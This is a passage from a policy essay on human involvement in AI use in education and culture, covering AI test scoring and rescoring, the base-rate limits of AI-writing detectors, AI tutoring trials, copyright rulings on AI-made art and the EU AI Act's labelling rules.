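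The random sample is a strength, but people read only a quarter of the answers, which Ofqual would not allow. A family or school district that doubts a score can request a human rescore, which costs $50 unless the score rises. The Dallas school district requested rescores of about 4,600 tests in 2024 and reported that about 2,000 of them received higher scores.

Dallas had every reason to choose tests it thought were marked too low, so that figure, like the one for insurance appeals, is not the error rate. Human scorers also disagree with each other on some essays, so a rescore would have raised some marks even if people had given the first ones. To separate the two effects, Texas would have to rescore a random set of machine-scored tests and a random set of human-scored ones. Still, the Dallas result shows that many children had marks a human reader would raise, and that they got the higher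 marks only because their district asked for a rescore and was prepared to pay for it.

### Why a detector's score is not a finding

Schools also use software to judge whether students wrote their own work. An AI detector looks for statistical patterns typical of machine-written text, such as predictable words, and produces a score. A score of 90 per cent does not mean the student is 90 per cent likely to have cheated, because that likelihood also depends on how many students cheat and which essays the school checks.

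Suppose a college has 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI. Its detector flags 80 per cent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The college could run the detector on every essay, or only on 60 that teachers already suspect, half of which AI wrote.

| | Every essay | Only suspected essays |
|---|---|---|
| Essays checked | 1,000 | 60 |
| Written by AI | 50 | 30 |
| AI essays flagged | 40 | 24 |
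| Honest essays flagged | 19 | 0.6 on average |
| Honest share of flagged essays | 32% | 2% |

The same score from the same software is wrong about a third of the time in the first column but hardly ever in the second. If only ten of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, about 70 per cent of the flagged students would be innocent.

The figures in the second column are also too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the teacher and the detector make unrelated mistakes. A teacher may suspect a student whose English is unusually formal, and the detector may flag the essay for the same reason. If the detector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the honest essays that teachers suspected, one flagged student in five would be innocent. Using a second detector, as JCQ suggests, has the same weakness if both respond to the same features.

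Error rates vary widely among AI-writing detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of these essays AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while an open-source one performed badly. A college therefore needs error rates for the detector it uses and for its own students, including those writing in a second language.

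Even a perfect detector could show only how much AI had influenced a text, not whose ideas it contained. In one of JCQ's real cases, an art student researched in their own language and translated the notes into English with DeepL, an AI translator. The school estimated that AI had influenced 98 per cent of the content. The student received no marks for the component because they had not declared the tool and the exam board could no longer tell which ideas were the student's own. A student who had asked a chatbot for the ideas might have received the same estimate, so someone would need to talk to the students and look at their notes to tell the two cases apart.

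To check whether a student wrote an essay, a teacher can compare it with work the student wrote in class, read earlier drafts and ask the student to explain an argument. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) accordingly tells exam boards to treat AI detection tools as sources of evidence and not as "sole determinants". As with other AI recommendations, it is better for the teacher to form a view before seeing the tool's score.

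Teachers can also find it hard to tell whether students have used AI. Booth (2026) reports in *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI* that students have told Ofqual's chief regulator they use AI without telling their teachers. Ofqual says in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (18 November 2026) that it is increasingly difficult to establish reliably whether long pieces of unsupervised writing are entirely a student's own. Ofqual will soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English. This is sensible because neither software nor a conscientious teacher can judge fairly without evidence, which supervised work provides.

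### Laws that require a human instructor

The 2021 resolution said that AI must not replace teachers, and two American states have passed similar requirements into law for their community colleges, which offer mainly two-year courses. A 2024 California law requires each course's instructor of record to be a person who meets the minimum qualifications for teaching it. A 2025 Illinois law bars colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a qualified teacher, though teachers may use it to support their work.

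These laws protect jobs as well as students, and they are easy to enforce because an inspector can check who is responsible for a course. They are much less specific about what that person must do. A college could put one qualified instructor in charge of a course in which students spend nearly all their time with a chatbot, and California's rule, at least, would not clearly prevent this. The instructor could become what Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body".

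The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, is considering wider rules. Its policy brief *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education* argues that most AI systems in education are "untested at scale" and that a binding international framework would be the most effective remedy. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks 15 national experts to propose how to develop a draft legal instrument by 31 December 2026. The instrument would apply the organisation's general AI convention to education.

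No draft is binding yet. In March 2026 the Council of Europe's education committee approved a revised work plan for the experts, with final outputs expected in November 2027, according to the *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (Council of Europe, 2026). The proposal may therefore arrive later than planned, and states would still have to negotiate the text and, if it became a treaty, ratify it. At the same meeting, the committee approved a draft recommendation on teaching people about AI, but recommendations are not binding.

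### Whether students learn

The European Parliament said that whether AI helps students learn depends on how teachers use it as well as on the AI itself. Bauckham went further in October 2026 and called "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI an assault on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026). Trials support parts of both views.

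AI has helped pupils when it advised their tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues studied 900 online tutors who taught mathematics to about 1,800 American schoolchildren. They gave a randomly chosen group of the tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say next to a struggling pupil. With the assistant, 66 per cent of pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62 per cent without it. The pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained most, about nine percentage points. Because pupils took the test straight after the lesson, it did not measure how much they remembered months later.

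Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British tutoring company, tested supervised AI tutoring in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The AI drafted each message to the pupil, and a human tutor could edit it before sending it. The trial involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils with the supervised AI solved 66.2 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and the companies were testing their own product.

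Students who used a chatbot on their own have done worse in some trials. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils given an ordinary chat version scored 48 per cent higher in practice, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI, than pupils who had never had it. Many of the pupils with the chatbot had simply asked it for the answers.

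Another group in the same trial used a version that gave hints instead of answers, based on solutions and common mistakes that teachers had supplied. Their practice marks rose by 127 per cent. The teachers' preparation prevented the harm to exam marks, which were about the same as those of pupils without AI.

Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library. On a later quiz about the library, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, and those who had not averaged 67 per cent. Developers who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

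A teacher does not always have to be present. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the AI, typically in less time. Nobody supervised their conversations, but the instructors had written the exercises, supplied the AI with worked solutions, and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. The students were also highly motivated, and the trial covered only two lessons.

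The trials differ in student age, subject and model, so their results cannot be ranked. In the trials with better results, students still had to do the thinking. In most of these, a teacher had arranged this beforehand or a tutor did so during the lesson.

Tutors in the British trial could correct the AI's messages, but they sent about 76 per cent with no changes or tiny ones. Only five of 3,617 messages contained a factual error. Because no group used the AI without a tutor, the trial cannot show how much the tutors' supervision added. In Turkey, a teacher who corrected every mistake the ordinary chatbot made would have given pupils more reliable answers to copy.

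The resolution's central demand therefore protects fairness more than learning. A teacher who can change a wrong mark or reject a false accusation can keep a student from losing a university place. This does little for a student who hands in correct homework without understanding it, because the marks will look good. In Turkey, the loss of learning showed only when the pupils sat an exam without AI.

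## Human contribution in culture

Rules for education mostly protect students by ensuring that a teacher can correct the software. In culture, a person's power to change or stop an output is seldom enough, and what usually matters is how much of the finished work is their own. An editor who examines an AI-generated picture and decides to print it, with full power to reject it, takes a meaningful part in the decision to publish but has not drawn the picture.

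How much of a work a person contributed can determine who owns it, whether its publisher has to tell readers about the AI, and who gets a credit or an award. Each of these questions has its own rules, and a work can meet some of them but not others.

### Copyright and the human author

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) drew on more than 10,000 public comments and concluded that existing American law could deal with AI. Artists do not lose copyright by using AI as an aid. They own the human expression that people can perceive in the result. An artist might feed in a drawing that remains recognisable in the output, arrange AI-generated pieces creatively, or alter them creatively afterwards. Whether this is enough for copyright protection depends on the facts of each case.

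The US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone were not enough for copyright protection with the systems generally available at the time. A prompt conveys an idea, and copyright protects only the expression of an idea. The Office's example was a prompt for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the system, which also added an unrequested human hand. This reasoning will get weaker if image models come to follow detailed instructions closely, and the Office accepted that its answer might change with the technology.

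The Copyright Office can protect some parts of a work and not others. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected the text and the arrangement but not the AI-generated images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture with his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author, and the US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The court did not decide whether building and running the machine made Thaler the author, because he had given up that argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the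 courts nor the Copyright Office have clearly defined how much a human must contribute.

### Allen's 600 prompts

Jason Allen's case is closer to that line. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with the image generator Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He says he tried more than 600 prompts before he got an image he liked, then edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He applied to register the whole picture and sued when the Office refused.

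Allen compares his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The comparison has some force, because photographers do not design the faces and clouds in front of them and often take hundreds of pictures to get one they like. The Copyright Office replies that Midjourney's users cannot control what the system draws. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* explains that the Office relies on Midjourney's documentation, which describes a process based on probabilities and random noise. On this view, Allen chose a picture he liked but did not determine how it looked, and the effort he put into his prompts makes no difference.

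The dispute is over whether Allen can claim copyright in the whole picture, including the Midjourney image underneath his edits. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that the edits themselves added creative authorship. The Office has registered thousands of works made with AI, and Allen could probably have registered his picture by adding a short disclaimer that excluded the Midjourney image.

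The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A ruling may not settle how many prompts are enough, because the Office has asked the court to defer to its findings of fact. The court could uphold the Office's decision as reasonable without saying what it would have decided itself.

Ankit Sahni's case may be more informative about material that an artist feeds into a system. Sahni gave an AI program a sunset photograph he had taken and had it apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office found that the program had generated the expressive elements of the result. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026) reports that Sahni sued on 8 May 2026. Unlike Allen, he can point to his own photograph, and a court will have to consider how much of it survives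 in the picture.

### China, Italy and the European Parliament

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in 2023. A man had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger published it without his permission. The court held that he owned the copyright because the prompts and settings he chose, and the changes he made along the way, reflected his own aesthetic judgement. It awarded him 500 yuan.

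Later Chinese claimants have lost. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim to AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the claimant had not shown enough original choices. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim to an AI-generated picture of a pendant. The claimant had no original record of making it and offered a later reconstruction instead.

These rulings conflict less than they appear to, because some claimants had better evidence than others. The contrast with the United States is sharper. Allen's 600 prompts might well have earned him copyright in Beijing if he could prove what he had done, but the US Copyright Office considers them insufficient however well he documents them.

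Italy has written the human requirement into its copyright statute. Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, limits protection to works of human creativity, including those made with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual work. It leaves it to the courts to decide how much intellectual work is enough. Under the same law, professionals such as lawyers may use AI only to support their work. Human work must predominate, and they must tell their clients which AI systems they use.

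The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, takes a similar position for the EU. It restates the case law of the Court of Justice, under which a work must reflect its author's own intellectual creation and be expressed in an identifiable form. The Parliament wants content generated entirely by AI to stay unprotected, and the law to make clear that anyone may use it. The resolution is not binding, as NEMO's *European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI* (2026) points out. It also offers little to someone in Allen's position, whose picture is partly his own.

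The Parliament was more open to protecting machine-made work in 2021. The committee text behind its resolution that year proposed considering protection for AI-generated artistic creations "in order to encourage this form of creativity". By 2026, members were more worried that cheap AI content would drive human creators out of the market. Copyright would make that content even more profitable.

### Labels for text and realistic images

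The AI Act's labelling rules are meant to prevent deception, so they have little to do with who deserves credit. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, an organisation that uses AI to write or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public about matters of public interest. It is exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

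In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly. The term covers a newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council and a weather service's storm warning on social media. Fantasy novels and most product descriptions fall outside the rule.

The Commission also says that, for a text to count as reviewed, somebody with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine its substance and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have a second AI system check the first, or simply have an editorial policy. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

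This resembles the British regulator's test for human involvement in automated decisions, but that regulator also expects a record of what the human did. The European Commission's (2026) voluntary code of practice, published in June, lets publishers describe their general arrangements without documenting individual reviews. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026).

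The rule for images, audio and video is stricter, because deep fakes need a label even if an editor has examined them carefully. The Act defines deep fakes as AI-generated or altered content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic video of a politician giving a speech that never took place therefore needs a label, but a drawing of talking mice does not, because nobody would think it was real.

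A lighter rule applies when a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work. The artist or producer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A film can do this in its credits and an exhibition in its leaflet or on the entrance ticket, as long as people see the notice in time. The lighter rule does not help news publishers much, because the Commission holds that the standard labelling rule applies to works that are both informative and creative.

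In its 2021 resolution, the Parliament wanted both supervision of AI journalism by editors and labels on AI-generated texts. The AI Act, however, does not require a label if an editor has properly checked the text, so a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers.

### Studios, awards and music services

Professional rules have more varied aims, including protecting jobs, credits and income. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement that ran until May 2026. Under it, AI did not count as a writer, and material written by AI could not reduce a screenwriter's credit or pay. A studio could not require writers to use AI, and it had to tell them if any material it gave them to work from was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed.

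The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on consent and pay in its own 2023 agreement, which ran until the end of June 2026. A studio that wanted to create a digital replica of an actor had to pay for it and get the actor's consent to a reasonably specific use. If a studio wanted to replace human performers with wholly artificial ones, it had to notify the union and give it a chance to negotiate. A scene with a replica could therefore comply even if the actor had contributed nothing new to the scene. Copyright differs because consenting to the use of one's face does not make a person an author.

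Film and music awards compare people's achievements, so the amount of human work matters more directly. For the Oscars held in March 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences decided that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances. Its members were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship, but the Academy left that to their judgment and set no minimum. The Grammy rules, which the Recording Academy changed in 2023, do set a minimum. Only human creators can win, and their contribution must be meaningful and more than minimal. A song that is partly AI-generated can still be eligible.

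Music services also differ in how they find out about AI. The French streaming service Deezer has used its own software to detect and label fully AI-generated tracks since June 2025, and it keeps them out of its recommendations. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show what record labels and distributors disclose about AI use, including whether AI produced the vocals, instruments or post-production. Spotify's method can describe mixed works in much more detail, but it depends on people being honest. Deezer's software avoids that problem but can be wrong. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, went further and banned music made wholly or in substantial part by AI.

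### Recommendations and heritage

Human-made work can still fail to reach an audience if software decides what people see. The 2021 committee text therefore asked streaming services not to limit their suggestions to the most popular or profitable works. It also asked them to explain their recommendations where possible and let users switch off personalised ones. The European Parliament also called for indicators of cultural diversity and of how well services promote European works, including in music streaming.

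EU law already covers some of this. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest ones must offer an option that does not use profiling. Separate rules require video-on-demand services to reserve at least 30 per cent of their catalogues for European works and to give these works prominence. But a service could stock the required share of European films and still recommend them to hardly anyone. An indicator that counted what the service showed people would reveal this.

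The Parliament was much more enthusiastic about AI in cultural heritage. It wanted museums and researchers to use AI to catalogue objects, build three-dimensional models of historic sites, and monitor damage from war or climate change. It also suggested that AI could help customs officers find smuggled antiquities by directing them to the riskiest items. As with any routing rule, officers would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

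### An illustrated news feature

Suppose a local newspaper investigates the benefits office and publishes a feature about seasonal workers to whom the office wrongly denied benefits. A reporter interviews the workers and photographs one of them. An AI system drafts the article from her notes, and she rewrites half of it in her own words. The editor compares every claim with the documents, corrects two figures and approves the text.

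The feature has three illustrations. One is the reporter's photograph, with AI-corrected colours. AI generated the other two from short prompts, producing a realistic picture of a long queue that never formed outside the real office and a cartoon of a robot stamping forms.

| Part of the feature | Copyright in the United States | Label under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the reporter wrote | Yes | No |
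| AI passages the editor checked | No | No |
| Photograph with corrected colours | Yes | No |
| Realistic picture of the queue | No | Yes |
| Cartoon of the robot | No | No |

The editor's work removes the need for a label on the text but does not create copyright in the AI passages. Under American copyright law, a rival could copy those passages and the cartoon. The newspaper may still own copyright in its selection and arrangement of the parts, which would protect it if somebody copied the whole page. Readers cannot tell from the missing label which sentences a person wrote.

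The editor's approval of the picture of the queue does not help with either test. If the reporter creatively repainted some of the figures, she might own her changes, but the picture would still need a label as long as it could pass for a real photograph. The European Commission confirms that a label has no effect on copyright.

Changes after publication can also make a label necessary. If the newspaper's software shortens the approved article for mobile phones and rewrites some sentences, the new version needs a label unless the editor reviews it again. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* recommends that publishers also check their contracts with freelancers and distributors, so that whoever makes such changes remains responsible for labelling them.

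Professional rules would apply if a film studio wanted to adapt the story. If the studio had an AI system turn the feature into an outline and hired a screenwriter to develop it, the 2023 writers' agreement would require the studio to disclose where the outline came from. The outline could not reduce the writer's credit, even if an expert had checked every line of it. If the studio wanted a digital replica of a well-known actor to play the reporter, the actors' agreement would require consent and payment, and EU law would require disclosure, perhaps in the credits. An Oscar voter would then have to judge how much of the finished film was human work, with no rule for adding up these contributions.

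### Whether anyone can prove a human contribution

All these rules depend on facts that outsiders can rarely see. The Copyright Office relies largely on what applicants tell it. It asked Allen for the original Midjourney image and the edited version, but his picture was already famous for being made with AI. A lesser-known applicant who did not mention AI might have received a registration for the whole picture. Applicants who lie take a risk, because American courts can disregard a registration obtained with information the applicant knew was false.

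The AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. These marks can show that AI produced an image, but not whether an artist then changed it substantially.

Artists can protect themselves by keeping their sketches, drafts and layered image files. A list of prompts is useful in China, but in the United States it mainly proves effort, which is not enough for copyright. Records made during the work are better evidence than later reconstructions, though AI can also produce convincing fake drafts.

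### Whether editors really review the text

A publisher could claim the labelling exemption for articles that nobody has read properly. An editor who approves 80 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, including fact-checking. The Commission's guidelines exclude such cursory approval, but an authority would have trouble detecting it if the publisher kept no record of individual reviews. Here too, it would take little effort to plant errors in some articles and check whether editors catch them.

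Even if publishers are honest, the rule may affect little text. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich says the rule's practical impact could be quite limited because it covers only content that no human has reviewed or edited.

There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. If every article written with AI had a label, readers would see the same notice on a carefully checked investigation and on automated spam, and they might soon ignore it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to employ editors and makes somebody legally responsible for the text. These advantages depend on editors having enough time, so a publisher that uses the exemption should at least record who checked each article and what they changed.

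### Artists who use AI openly

Strict rules can also put honest artists at a disadvantage. An artist who discloses AI use may lose part of a copyright claim or a place on a music service, while a competitor who conceals it keeps both. The more artists stand to lose by disclosing AI use, the more tempted they are to hide it, which makes the labels less reliable.

Some artists also need AI in order to work. The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his ability to speak and sing after a stroke in 2013. In 2024 he released a song for which his team had used AI to make another singer's performance sound like Travis. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the recording and cited it as an example of AI used as a tool. A rule based only on how much of the sound had passed through an AI system might have excluded the recording, even though people wrote the song, sang it and shaped the result.

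Rules based on what a person contributed are therefore fairer to such artists than rules based on how much AI they used. On this view, the American disclaimer is a fairly mild burden, because Allen would have kept the rights to everything he added himself. Bandcamp's ban is harder on artists in a similar position. It applies when AI made a "substantial part" of the music, so a musician who wrote every note could still break it by having AI perform them.
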